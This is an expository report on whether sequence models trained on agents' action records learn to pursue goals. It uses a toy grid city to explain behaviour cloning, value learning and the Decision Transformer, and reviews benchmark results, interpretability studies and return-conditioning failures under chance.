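# Do models trained to predict agents' actions learn how to pursue goals?

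## The question and the terms it needs

A model of behaviour is a machine learning system trained on records of agents' past actions to predict their next ones. An agent is anything that acts in an environment and leaves a record, such as a driver in a city, a chess program, or software still learning a game. During training, the model receives the record up to some moment and outputs a probability for each possible next action. The training procedure then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the action the agent took. The agent's success doesn't affect the model's score, so a model trained on bad drivers scores well by predicting bad driving. Language models begin their training in much the same way, with text as the record and the next piece of a word as the action.

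If a model trained on thousands of trips across a city, each written as a list of turns, predicts the next turn well, can it also get a driver to an address that none of those trips went to? Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this question in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They used a dataset of Manhattan taxi rides to construct routes over the street map, each consisting of an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to predict the next direction, and asked them for routes between pairs of intersections kept out of training. Handling a new pair is easier than reaching a new address, because the origin and destination may both appear in the training data, paired with other intersections.

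The example raises the question of whether a model that learns to predict agents also learns how to reach goals, in a form that someone can use.

### A small world

We can define the terms using a small city laid out as a three-by-three grid. A building fills the middle square, so walkers have to go around it. Every walk starts at A1 and ends at the café in C3.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | A3 | B3 | C3: café |
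| **2** | A2 | building | C2: mud |
| **1** | A1: start | B1 | C1 |

The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the square where the walker stands. An *action* is a step north, south, east or west. After each action, the walker receives a *reward*, a number that measures progress on the task: −1 for an ordinary step, −2 for a step into the mud at C2, and an extra +10 for arriving at the café. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s, usually written π(a | s).

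A *trajectory* is the record of the states, actions and rewards of one whole walk, in order, and the *return* is the sum of those rewards. Going north and then east takes four steps and earns −1 −1 −1 +9 = 6. Going east and then north leads through the mud and earns −1 −1 −2 +9 = 5. The *return-to-go* is the sum of rewards from the present step onward, so a walker who has reached A3 on the northern route has a return-to-go of 8. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the general definitions, which also allow for chance in where an action leads and a discount that makes later rewards count for less, neither of which this example includes.

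### Ways of learning from a record

Suppose the data hold 100 walks, 70 by the northern route and 30 by the eastern one. *Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to predict the recorded actions without using reward. Chen, Ganguly and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning*, write its objective as maximising the average of log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs of state and action. At A1 that average is 0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the policy gives to north. It is highest at p = 0.7, so the trained policy matches the walkers' mix of routes. If it samples its actions from its predictions, it earns 5.7 per walk on average, the same as the walkers. *Filtered behaviour cloning* does this using only the highest-return part of the data, here the 70 northern walks, so the resulting policy always goes north.

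*Offline reinforcement learning* has another aim: to learn the best policy one can from a fixed set of trajectories, without acting during training. Many of its methods rest on *value learning*, which estimates the future return of each state or action from the estimates for the states that follow. With Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s, and s′ for the state that comes next, the rule in a world without chance or discounting is

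Q(s, a) = reward + the largest Q(s′, a′) over the actions a′ available in s′.

In the small world, we calculate the value of each move by working backwards from the café. Moving east from B3 is worth 9. Moving east from A3 subtracts 1 and leads to B3, so it is worth 8. In the same way, moving north is worth 7 from A2 and 6 from A1. Moving east from A1, along the other side, is worth 5. A policy that picks the move with the higher value therefore goes north from A1, regardless of what share of the walkers did.

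A *sequence model* predicts the next item in a sequence from all the items before it. A trajectory is a sequence (A1, north, −1, A2, north, −1 and so on), so a model of the kind that predicts words can also predict steps. When trained to predict only the actions, it performs behaviour cloning with a policy that depends on the whole record so far, not just the present square. Researchers can also write a goal into the sequence. Vafa and colleagues put the destination at the front, and the Decision Transformer takes a requested return. Training a model to predict actions given the return that followed, and then asking it for a high return, is called *return-conditioned supervised learning*.

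### Habit, world model and planning procedure

Now let every recorded walker take the northern route. A model that predicts these walks perfectly might contain very different things.

It might contain only *habits*, entries of the form "in this situation, agents do this". Four habits are enough: go north at A1 and A2, and go east at A3 and B3. These habits don't include any information about where a step leads.

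It might contain a *world model*, information that predicts how the environment responds to actions. For example, going north from A1 leads to A2, going east from A1 leads to B1, and going north from B1 is blocked by the building. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines the term in nearly the same way. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, use it more narrowly. They require only that a network represent the present state of the world in some non-trivial way, and leave the effects of actions to later work. By their criteria, a network that tracks the walker's square could qualify without any information about the streets. Even a complete street map is not enough to predict the walker's next step, because something must also select one of the possible steps, and a habit could do this.

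It might instead contain a *planning procedure*, which chooses an action by working out what it would lead to. The procedure follows both routes through the world model, adds up the rewards on each and outputs the first step of the better one. The part that represents future steps is called *look-ahead*. In lecture slides on reinforcement learning, Machado defines planning more broadly, as any computation that takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy. That would include calculations finished long before the walk begins. The narrower sense, planning at the moment of choice, is the one that matters for how a trained network behaves in new situations.

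Psychologists have long made a similar distinction in animals. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, behaviour is goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what an action brings about and if the animal wants that outcome at the time. The standard experiment changes how much the animal wants the outcome. As *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing* describes it, experimenters let rats eat their fill of the food at the end of a path. Heavily trained rats keep following the path, while moderately trained ones adjust. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains that looking up a stored value takes little computation, while searching through a model takes more but adapts when circumstances change. On this account, the Q-values worked out above count as habit. They give the best route to the café in C3, but if the café moves to C1, north still has the highest value until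 new experience corrects it.

On the familiar walks, a model with habits alone, a model with a street map and habits, and a model with a street map and a planning procedure all give north a probability of 1 at A1, and they continue to agree all the way to the café. Their training scores therefore match, and a million more walks of the same kind would not distinguish them. A barrier between A3 and B3, marked in the input, would distinguish the planning model from the other two. The models that rely on habits would still predict north at A1, while the planning model would predict east. Even if the map is accurate, the model with a map and habits has the information that the northern route is shut but no procedure for using it to find a detour.

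Accurate prediction can be even less informative than this. Vafa and colleagues imagine a variant of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and nobody wins. With 1,000 rows, a model that ignores the board and gives each column a probability of one seventh names a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is illegal only once it is full.

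The cause of a model's errors can also be ambiguous. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue that a model can make an impossible turn because its map is wrong or because it has lost its place on a correct map. They treat holding a map, locating oneself on it and steering towards a destination as separate capacities, so they dispute Vafa and colleagues' interpretation of the taxi models' errors.

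### The four tests

Prediction scores cannot settle the question, so the evidence has to come from how a model behaves when someone uses it and from what researchers find inside it. Four tests cover most of what people have meant by "learning how to pursue goals".

| Test | Pass | Fail | A pass in the small world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal on request | A goal named in the input changes the model's actions, and the model reaches that goal | The actions stay the same, or change without reaching the goal | A request for a return of 5 produces the eastern route, a request for 6 the northern one |
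| Improvement on the recorded agents | Acting by itself, the model earns a higher return than the agents in its data | It earns the same or less | Every recorded walker steps to B1 and back before setting off, for a return of 4; the model goes straight to the café for 6 |
| Transfer to new goals or settings | The model succeeds with a goal or layout absent from its data, with no further training | It falls back on the old routes or breaks down | The model reaches C1 on request, though no recorded walk ended there |
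| Internal planning | The network represents future steps, and altering that representation alters the action | No such representation turns up, or altering it makes no difference | At A1 the network represents B3 as a coming square; replacing it with C1 turns the first step east |

Goal on request is the easiest of these tests to pass by habit. If the data contain many walks to each of two destinations, a model can learn a habit that includes the destination, such as "go north when the destination is C3", and it needs no map to apply it.

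Whether a model improves on its data depends on the baseline. The clone trained on 70 northern and 30 eastern walks earns 5.7 if it draws from its predictions, but 6 if it always takes the likeliest action. In the second case it beats the average walker without any information about reward, because most walkers happened to take the better route. Filtered behaviour cloning is a fairer baseline than the average walker, and the best single trajectory in the data is a harder one to beat. Levine and colleagues point out that real improvement requires a policy to act differently from its data somewhere, so the learning method has to estimate what would have happened if the recorded agents had acted differently.

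Transfer comes in degrees, from a new pairing of known places to a closed street to a different city. There is reason to expect clones to struggle with it, because a first mistake makes further ones more likely. For example, a clone of the northern walkers that mistakenly steps east lands in B1, for which it has no data. If a clone errs with probability ε on familiar states, the known upper bound on its expected mistakes over H steps, given by Levine and colleagues, grows with H²ε. The bound grows only with Hε if the clone also gets correct answers for the states it strays into. A model can therefore fail a transfer test because its mistakes accumulate, even if it has learned a usable map.

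Researchers usually test for internal planning with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's internal activity. Li and colleagues warn that the fact may be readable from the input by equally simple means, in which case the probe's success is not evidence of what the network has computed. The network may also carry information that it never uses, so researchers alter the representation and check whether the action changes. A probe for look-ahead can also succeed when the network doesn't look ahead. Every northern walker at A2 stands at B3 two steps later, so a probe for "the square two steps ahead" will succeed on any network that represents the present square. The probe is informative only where the same square can lead to different futures. A probe that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the fact is absent, because the network may store it in a form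 that the probe cannot read.

### Who left the records

The significance of a pass depends on whose behaviour the model learned to predict. A random walker in the small world eventually takes every street, so its records contain the whole map but no skill. If a model trained on those records walks to the café in four steps, it didn't get that skill by copying. But improving on a random walker is easy, since almost any sensible policy does.

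By contrast, every step in the records of a searcher, such as a chess engine or a shortest-path algorithm, is the output of a search. Some people argue that a model that imitates planners well enough must become a planner itself. A model trained on these records can reach the café in four steps by imitation alone, and may be unable to improve on the recorded walks. The best walks from A1 also never touch C1 or C2, so a model trained on them has no data about half of the streets.

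Unlike either of these, records of a learner show improvement, because the early walks are poor and the later ones good. A sequence model with a long enough memory could in principle learn how the agent improves, as well as the actions themselves. Human records are the most mixed, because people act partly from habit and partly from plans, make mistakes, and respond to things that nobody wrote down, including their own aims.

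Chen and colleagues note that the two main traditions assume different sources of data. Imitation learning, which includes behaviour cloning, assumes demonstrations by experts, while offline reinforcement learning accepts data from any policy. Both need coverage of the environment. Levine and colleagues observe that if no trajectory goes near the high-reward part of an environment, it may be impossible to discover that part from the data. Vafa and colleagues compared three sources on a single map: shortest paths, shortest paths under randomly altered street lengths, and random walks. Their datasets also differed in size, from 2.9 million sequences of shortest paths to 91 million random walks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the source.

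A score that shows an achievement by a model trained on one source of data can therefore be mere copying by a model trained on another, so this report considers the evidence separately for each source. The sources are software agents of mixed skill, agents that are still learning or experimenting, walkers and search algorithms on graphs, chess players and engines, people playing video games, and people writing.

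## The Decision Transformer and the request for a high score

The Decision Transformer is a sequence model trained by return-conditioned supervised learning on records of both good and bad software agents. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Decision Transformer* as a way to do offline reinforcement learning without value learning. Its training does not favor high returns over low ones, so any improvement on the recorded agents has to come from good prediction combined with the request for a high return.

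### From record to request

The method starts by rewriting each trajectory. It replaces the reward at every step with the return-to-go and puts that number in front of the state and the action:

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, R̂_T, s_T, a_T, where R̂_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T.

In the small city with the café, the northern walk becomes (6, A1, north, 7, A2, north, 8, A3, east, 9, B3, east). The eastern walk becomes (5, A1, east, 6, B1, east, 7, C1, north, 9, C2, north). We can fill in these numbers only after the walk has ended. Chen and colleagues preferred them to plain rewards because they wanted the actions to depend on future reward, which a user can ask for, rather than on past rewards.

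A transformer then reads the last K steps, or 3K items. A mask hides everything that comes later. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that the order of the three items is only a convention, provided the network cannot see future rewards, states or actions when it predicts an action. At each state the network predicts the action. For discrete actions, such as compass directions, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the recorded action. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded values.

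The loss measures only errors in the predicted actions. Chen and colleagues found that also predicting states or returns did not improve performance. The standard training therefore does not require the network to learn what an action leads to, although it may learn this if it helps to predict actions.

To use the trained model, someone writes a target return in front of the starting state. Suppose the target is 6 at A1. The model outputs north, the walker arrives at A2 with a reward of −1, and the program subtracts that reward from the target, leaving 7. The model's next input is a target of 7 at A2, as in the recorded northern walks, and the process repeats until the walker reaches the café.

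Bayes' rule describes what a perfectly trained model would do with the request, if we ignore the earlier history:

P(a | s, R) = P(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s).

The first factor, P(a | s), is plain behaviour cloning. The request multiplies it by the probability that the action led to a return of R. With the earlier data of 70 northern and 30 eastern walks, a request for 6 raises the probability of north from 0.7 to 0.7 × 1 / 0.7 = 1. (In a world with chance, a reckless action that happened to pay off gains weight in the same way.)

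The formula gives no result for a requested return of 7 at A1, because no walk from there earned 7. A trained network still outputs an action, by extrapolating from the returns in its data. Users often depend on such extrapolation. For example, Chen and colleagues requested about five times the highest return in the dataset for the Atari games Qbert and Seaquest.

Chen and colleagues cite two earlier approaches, both from 2019, that train a network to predict actions given a target return. These are upside-down reinforcement learning, by Srivastava and colleagues, and reward-conditioned policies, by Kumar, Peng and Levine. Chen and colleagues describe the second as the closest to theirs, equivalent to a Decision Transformer with K = 1, and say the practical differences are mainly in the architecture and the length of the history.

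The Trajectory Transformer, which Janner, Li and Levine published in the same year as the Decision Transformer, predicts states and returns as well as actions, so it can generate possible continuations of an episode. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how it replaces the requested return with beam search. Beam search extends several candidate sequences one item at a time and keeps the most promising. This is planning in the narrow sense, but the programmers wrote the search and ran it on top of the network's predictions. The Decision Transformer has no such search, so any planning it does has to happen inside the network while it computes a single action.

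### Short paths from random walks

Chen and colleagues introduce their method with a shortest-path problem in which the data come from random walks. For a simple version in the small city, suppose every walker tosses a coin at each square and keeps walking until the café. The building in the middle leaves a ring of eight squares with two exits each, so a walker starting at A1 needs 16 steps on average. One walker in 16 goes straight to the café by the northern route, and only these walkers earn a return of 6. A model that clones all the walks gives north a probability of one half at A1. But every walk with a return of 6 starts by going north, so a model asked for a return of 6 produces a four-step walk.

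The model can do this without comparing routes. It only needs habits such as "at A1, when the request is 6, go north", because the random walkers already explored the routes and the return-to-go marks the walkers that happened to go straight.

The experiment used a directed graph with 20 nodes and 1,000 random walks of 10 steps. Each step gave a reward of −1 until the walker reached the goal, so the return was minus the length of the path. A user would have to know the shortest distance to know what return to request, so Chen and colleagues trained the model to predict the return-to-go as well, and had it generate its own request at each node. They multiplied the model's probability for a path of length k by (11 − k)¹⁰, which strongly favours short paths. The weighting raises the odds of a three-step path over a six-step one by a factor of (8/5)¹⁰, or about 110. If the model assigns a probability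 of 2% to three steps and 30% to six, the weighted odds are about 7 to 1 in favour of three. A length to which the model assigns almost no probability from the current node remains close to zero after the weighting.

The generated paths were nearly as short as possible. Most matched a segment of some recorded walk, but 15.8% matched none, so the model had joined pieces of different walks (stitching). Generating a new request at every node probably helped, because the model could take the best continuation from each node regardless of how it got there. In the other experiments, the user sets the target once, at the start.

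The model easily beat the agents in its data, but those agents moved at random, which makes them a weak baseline. The graph and the goal also stayed the same, so the experiment gives little evidence of whether the model could find a path to a different node.

### Compared with copying the best episodes

If a high request mainly selects the recorded behaviour that went well, filtered behaviour cloning should work about as well. Chen and colleagues tested this by ranking the data by episode return and cloning the top 10%, 25% or 40%. Choosing the best percentage requires trials in the environment, which offline reinforcement learning rules out, so they presented the method as a way to understand the Decision Transformer, not as a practical competitor. They also compared the Decision Transformer with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a value-learning method that makes pessimistic estimates to avoid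 overrating actions.

One set of experiments used D4RL, a public benchmark of recorded episodes. In three of its tasks, simulated legged bodies called HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker earn reward for moving forward, and a score of 100 matches an expert policy. Across nine datasets from these tasks, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, against 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for cloning. The individual cloning scores actually average 47.7, and the paper seems to have swapped this figure with the average that includes a fourth task, Reacher.

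| Source of the data | Decision Transformer | CQL | Cloning all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium: one policy of middling skill | 61.4 | 60.5 | 61.4 |
| Medium-replay: the records of an agent learning up to that skill | 62.0 | 40.5 | 22.9 |
| Medium-expert: half middling, half expert | 100.8 | 90.7 | 58.7 |

On data from a single middling policy, asking the Decision Transformer for a high return worked no better than plain cloning. It helped only when the data mixed good and bad episodes, because the request could then select the good ones. On the medium-expert data, the model matched the expert that had supplied half of the episodes. Its lead over cloning on the medium-replay data comes partly from an odd result on HalfCheetah, where cloning all the data scored 4.3 but cloning the best 40% scored 41.1.

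Filtered cloning did just as well as the Decision Transformer. Over the medium and medium-replay data, including Reacher, cloning the top 10% averaged 56.7, while the Decision Transformer's reported average was 56.1. Its scores in the individual rows average 54.9, which would put it slightly further behind. Its lead over value learning has not lasted. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) compares methods on the same nine tasks and lists a total of 688.8 points for IQL, a later value-learning method, and 685.4 for the Decision Transformer.

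The Key-to-Door experiment separates the two approaches from value learning more clearly. An agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and ends in a room with a door. It receives a reward at the door only if it picked up the key. The data came from agents that acted at random and succeeded in 3.1% of episodes.

| Success rate | 1,000 random episodes | 10,000 random episodes |
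|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 71.8% | 94.6% |
| Cloning only the successful episodes | 69.9% | 95.1% |
| CQL | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Cloning all episodes | 1.4% | 1.6% |

Value learning has to propagate the reward at the door back to the key one step at a time, through a room where nothing happens. Return-to-go labels link the final outcome directly to the step where the agent picks up the key. The model improves greatly on the recorded agents, but filtered cloning, which copies only successful episodes, does equally well with roughly 31 of them in the smaller dataset. Even a random agent's successful episodes contain more steps towards the key and the door than away from them, because an agent that wanders too far runs out of time. A model that learns this tendency can act far more purposefully than any agent in its training data.

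The same advantage appeared when Chen and colleagues withheld all of Hopper's reward until the end of each episode. On the medium-expert data, CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while the Decision Transformer's fell only from 107.6 to 107.3. Filtered cloning, which the delay doesn't affect because it uses only an episode's total return, scored 102.6.

Filtering fails on Atari. Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each game on 1% of a learning agent's records, or 500,000 of 50 million transitions. (The later Multi-Game Decision Transformer used one network for many games.) Scores are scaled so that 0 matches random play and 100 matches a professional player.

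| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Cloning all the data | Cloning the top 10% | Decision Transformer with a one-step history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 | 73.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 | 13.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Filtering here discards nine tenths of a dataset that is already small. Chen and colleagues suggest that their model benefits from all the trajectories, including those with returns far from the one requested. That is plausible, since the model can still learn to interpret the screen from a bad game of Breakout. Unlike filtering, return conditioning therefore lets the model learn about the game from poor episodes while taking its behaviour from better ones. But cloning all the data is the stronger baseline on Atari, and compared with that, requesting a high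 return helps a lot on Breakout, modestly on Pong and not at all on Qbert. The Breakout score also varied widely between the three training runs, with a reported spread of 97.5 points, so the lead over CQL is uncertain.

Chen and colleagues also report that requesting a return above the highest one recorded worked on some games, such as Seaquest, and they take this as a sign that the model can sometimes extrapolate. This is their most direct evidence that the model can improve on the best recorded episode and not just on the average one. However, its Seaquest score was only 2.5% of the way from random play to a professional player's score.

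### What the transformer contributes

The last column of the Atari table gives the model's scores when its history contains only the current step. The score falls from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong and from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout. This is surprising because each state already includes several recent frames, which show how things are moving. Chen and colleagues suggest that the longer history helps the model identify which policy produced the actions. The agent that made these records changed as it learned, so its earlier moves are a clue to how skilled it was at the time and what it would do next.

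The history matters more than the requested return in all four games. The cloning model in the table has the same architecture as the Decision Transformer but receives no return as input. It scores 85.2 on Pong, while the version with a requested return and a one-step history scores 2.5. Much of the success on Atari therefore seems to come from recognising the recorded player and continuing its play.

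On the locomotion tasks, by contrast, the transformer seems to add little. Emmons, Eysenbach, Kostrikov and Levine studied a much simpler method, RvS, in which a small ordinary network predicts the action from the current state and a desired return-to-go, without history or attention. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, RvS matches the Decision Transformer on most of the D4RL locomotion datasets with a small fraction of the parameters, which suggests that the performance on these tasks comes from including the return in the input.

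Both methods also do poorly in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal and success often depends on stitching. On the two medium-sized mazes, Yang and Zhang list scores of 4.3 and 1.2 for the Decision Transformer and 4.5 and 7.7 for RvS. IQL, which uses value learning, scores 71.2 and 70. Replacing the small network with a transformer did not narrow that gap.

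RvS and the Atari results are compatible. In locomotion, the positions and speeds of the joints contain nearly everything needed to choose an action, so the history adds little. The Atari models had to learn from images and from a small sample of a changing agent's play. The more useful information the past contains, the more the transformer helps, and this benefit does not depend on planning.

### How closely the model follows a request

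If a model pursues goals on request, its return should rise and fall with the return the user asks for. Chen and colleagues varied the return they requested from the Decision Transformer over a wide range and found a strong correlation between requested and achieved returns on every task. For Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker, they describe the match as almost perfect.

Yang and Zhang's results are much less favourable. They requested returns across the benchmark's whole range, ran 30 episodes for each target and measured the typical gap between the requested and achieved scores. For the Decision Transformer, the gap averaged 21.4 points over nine datasets. It was as small as 11.4 on Hopper's medium-replay data but 29.2 on HalfCheetah's medium data, where they report that the achieved score barely changed with the target. For comparison, a model that always scored 43 would have a gap of about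 30 if the targets were spread evenly from 0 to 100.

This failure is partly unsurprising because the medium data come from one policy and contain few examples of how to score 10 or 90. But the gap on HalfCheetah is just as large, at 30.9, with the medium-replay data, which record an agent at many stages of learning. Chen and colleagues used the same kind of data when they reported a near-perfect match. The requested returns may have covered different ranges in the two studies. If so, the model's scores could match requests within the range of its data but not outside it.

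Yang and Zhang's remedy, Q-ALIGN DT, adds value learning, so the model also estimates the future return of each action. Training penalizes the model whenever a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated value, or a lower request leads to one with a higher value. The average gap falls from 21.4 to 9.0 points, and the total score on the nine locomotion datasets rises from 685.4 to 856.9. Much of this large improvement in pursuing goals on request comes from a component that learns about consequences directly, so it doesn't show what predicting agents' actions can achieve alone.

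Yang and Zhang also tested transfer by having the models trained on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data run at a specified speed, a task the models had not been trained on. Faster running usually earns more reward in the original task, so Yang and Zhang converted each target speed into a requested return. The Decision Transformer scored −764.6, where scores closer to zero are better. Q-ALIGN DT scored −142.3, within the range of −273.6 to −38.6 for methods trained on the speed task itself. The Decision Transformer's data included both middling and expert running, but requesting a return did not control its speed precisely enough to produce the speeds in between.

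Another possible source of the problem is how the return enters the network. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that only the latest return-to-go can guide the next action. The difference between two successive returns-to-go is the reward received between them, so the older values only record past rewards. In standard environments, the states and actions already contain everything about the past that matters for the decision.

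In their redesign, the transformer reads only states and actions, and the latest return adjusts the transformer's output just before the model predicts the action. This raised the score on Hopper's medium data from 68.3 to 99.4, far above the 65.9 that Chen and colleagues obtained by cloning the top 10% of the data. On HalfCheetah's medium data, it gained only half a point. The redundant earlier returns seem to do little harm, because hiding them from the original model changed its scores by at most 1.5 points on any dataset. The larger gains must come from how the redesign feeds in the latest return.

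A follow-up, *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), again takes the return out of the sequence, this time merging it with the states before or after the transformer processes them. It also notes that a target set too high or too low generally impairs a Decision Transformer, so a user has to know roughly what return is achievable before requesting one. A planner wouldn't have this problem, because it could work out the best achievable return from its model of the environment.

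### Inside two small models

Behaviour alone can't show how the network turns a request into an action. Chen and colleagues first examined the network's internals using a version of the Key-to-Door model that also predicted the return. Its estimate of success changed during the episode. Its attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier items, concentrated on the steps where the agent picked up the key or reached the door. The network had therefore learned which events matter for the outcome. Predicting whether an episode will succeed is useful for choosing actions, but it doesn't require a representation of the steps between the current state and the outcome.

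In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph Bloom examined a model small enough to analyze in detail, with one layer and two attention heads. Its only inputs were the current view and the requested return. The task is to reach a green square in a grid world where obstacles move at random. Hitting an obstacle or a wall gives a reward of −1, surviving to the end without reaching the goal gives 0, and reaching the goal gives a positive reward that shrinks with time. The training data came from a reinforcement learning agent while that agent was still learning.

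The model followed requests for these three outcomes. When Bloom asked for a score of −1, it walked into obstacles and avoided the goal. When he asked for 0, it avoided both, and when he asked for 0.9, it went to the goal. It did not learn to match scores between 0 and 0.9, which would have required it to reach the goal earlier or later.

Bloom then replaced the output of one component at a time with its average. Without one attention head, the model hit obstacles even when the requested return was 0.9. Without the other, it entered the goal from above when the requested return was −1. He summarises the behaviour as rules that combine the requested return with what is in front of the agent, such as "if the request is high and an obstacle is ahead, don't go forward".

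These habits depend on the requested score but contain no information about later squares. Some also depended on how the input was encoded. Obstacles were encoded as 6 and the goal as 8, so the network received similar inputs for the two, and early versions of the model avoided the goal as well as the obstacles. Bloom calls the analysis a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence. He had also simplified the network to make it easier to interpret, and a one-layer network has little capacity to look ahead.

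His next model, in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, had three layers and a history of nine steps. The agent sees either a key or a ball at the start, walks down a corridor and has to choose the matching object at the end. The training data contained 24,000 episodes from a trained agent, with a lot of randomness added to its choices in two thirds of them. The model walks to the matching object when the requested score is 0.9 and to the other object when it is 0. It can therefore use the same information to succeed or to fail, but it mostly follows a fixed routine, and its only real decision is whether to turn left or right at the end.

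In one of the four possible layouts, the model does something that resembles planning. When the request is 0.9, it turns around at the end of the corridor, looks at the first object again and then goes to the correct one. It already has the information that a second look would provide, since with a request of 0 in the same position it turns towards the wrong object 88% of the time. The turn may be a habit copied from the recorded agent. Bloom had not yet traced the computation behind it, and neither of his analyses tested for a representation of future steps. He suggested mazes as a better place to look for something like search.

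## When a high score was luck

Every route in the small city has a fixed return, so a walker who earned 6 must have taken the northern route. In most environments, chance also affects the return, so a high one can come from a good choice or a lucky outcome. A return-conditioned model prompted with a high return predicts what agents did in the episodes that ended well, so it will gamble if many of those agents gambled and won.

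### How the request selects gamblers

With unlimited data, the training loss is lowest for a model that outputs exactly P(a | s, R). This is the share of agents that took action a, among all those that were in state s and went on to earn R. The probability that a and R occur together equals both P(a | s) × P(R | s, a) and P(R | s) × P(a | s, R), which yields the Bayes formula from the previous section:

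P(a | s, R) = P(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s).

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use this formula to analyse when the method fails. The formula does not include an action's average return, so when the request is for a win, it makes no difference how much the losing gamblers lost.

Two of their examples consist of a single decision. They contain a small probability ε, which we can set to 0.1.

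| Example | Action | How often the recorded agent took it | Outcome | Average return | How often the model takes it when asked for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gamble against a sure payment | Sure payment | 50% | Always 0.9 | 0.9 | 0% |
| | Gamble | 50% | 1 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 100% |
| Two gambles | Good gamble | 10% | 1 with probability 0.9, otherwise 0 | 0.9 | 50% |
| | Bad gamble | 90% | 1 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 50% |

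In the example with a sure payment, 5% of recorded episodes earned 1, and the agent gambled in all of them. The formula therefore gives the gamble a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1. The model earns 0.1 on average, while a plain clone of the same data earns 0.5, so asking for the best recorded return makes the model worse than the agent it learned from. Filtered behaviour cloning has the same problem if the filter is too strict, since the top 5% of episodes are all lucky gambles. Cloning the top half works much better, because sure payments outnumber lucky gambles there by nine to one.

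Requesting a return of 0.9 would solve this problem, since agents earned 0.9 only by taking the sure payment. But the user would have to know that 0.9 is the best return an agent can reliably get, even though the highest return in the data is 1.

With two gambles, no requested return makes the model reliably pick the good one. If the requested return is 1, the model picks the good gamble with probability 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.18 = 0.5, because the recorded agent's strong preference for the bad gamble exactly offsets that gamble's lower chance of winning. The model's average return is then 0.5, although always picking the good gamble would give 0.9. The only other return in the data is 0, and requesting it makes the model pick the bad gamble about 99% of the time, for an average return of 0.11. Value learning finds the good gamble from the same data because it picks the action that was followed by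 the higher average return.

The model's predictions are accurate in both examples. Half of the agents that won in the two-gamble example really had taken the good gamble. If a model also predicted the returns and the recorded agent's unconditional choices, someone could apply the formula in reverse and calculate the good gamble's chance of winning as 0.5 × 0.18 / 0.1 = 0.9. The knowledge needed to choose well would then be available from the model's outputs, but asking for a high return is the wrong way to get it. (In a longer task, this calculation would give the return an action leads to if the recorded agent makes all the later choices, so it could improve only the next step.)

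### How much chance the method tolerates

Brandfonbrener and colleagues' Theorem 1 limits how far a model can fall short of a request. It covers episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and a model that has learned P(a | s, R) perfectly. Write f(s) for the return requested in state s. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- **Return coverage.** From every starting state s₁, at least a fraction α of the recorded episodes earned exactly f(s₁).
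- **Near-deterministic dynamics.** Each action in each state has one usual reward and one usual next state, and anything else happens with probability at most ε.
- **Consistent targets.** After each step the request falls by the reward received, so f(s) = r + f(s′). The Decision Transformer's running subtraction does this.

Under these assumptions,

E[f(s₁)] − J ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²,

where J is the average return that the model achieves. The left side is the average shortfall between request and result.

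The term ε/α accounts for luck in the records. If a chance event has a probability of 0.001 at some step, and one episode in 100 earned the requested return, then up to a tenth of those episodes may have earned it because of that event. The 2 accounts for chance events during the model's own episode. One factor of H counts the steps at which a chance event can occur, and the other reflects how much a single event can reduce the return, which is at most the whole return.

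In a ten-step task with ε = 0.001, the model falls short by at most 0.4 out of a possible 10 if half of the recorded episodes earned the requested return. If only one in 100 did, the limit is 10.2, which guarantees nothing because the model can't lose more than 10. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the rare, high returns that a user is most likely to want. The limit is also fairly realistic. In the two-gamble example, it is 0.76 and the actual shortfall is 0.5. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use examples of this kind to show that no general limit could be tighter by more than a constant factor.

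When ε is zero, chance can affect only the starting state, and the shortfall is zero. A perfectly trained model then achieves any return that its data cover. If the data cover the best achievable return and the user requests it, the model performs as well as the best policy, even if the average recorded agent was poor. This strongly supports return conditioning, but the result assumes unlimited data, and the number of episodes needed to cover the best return can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

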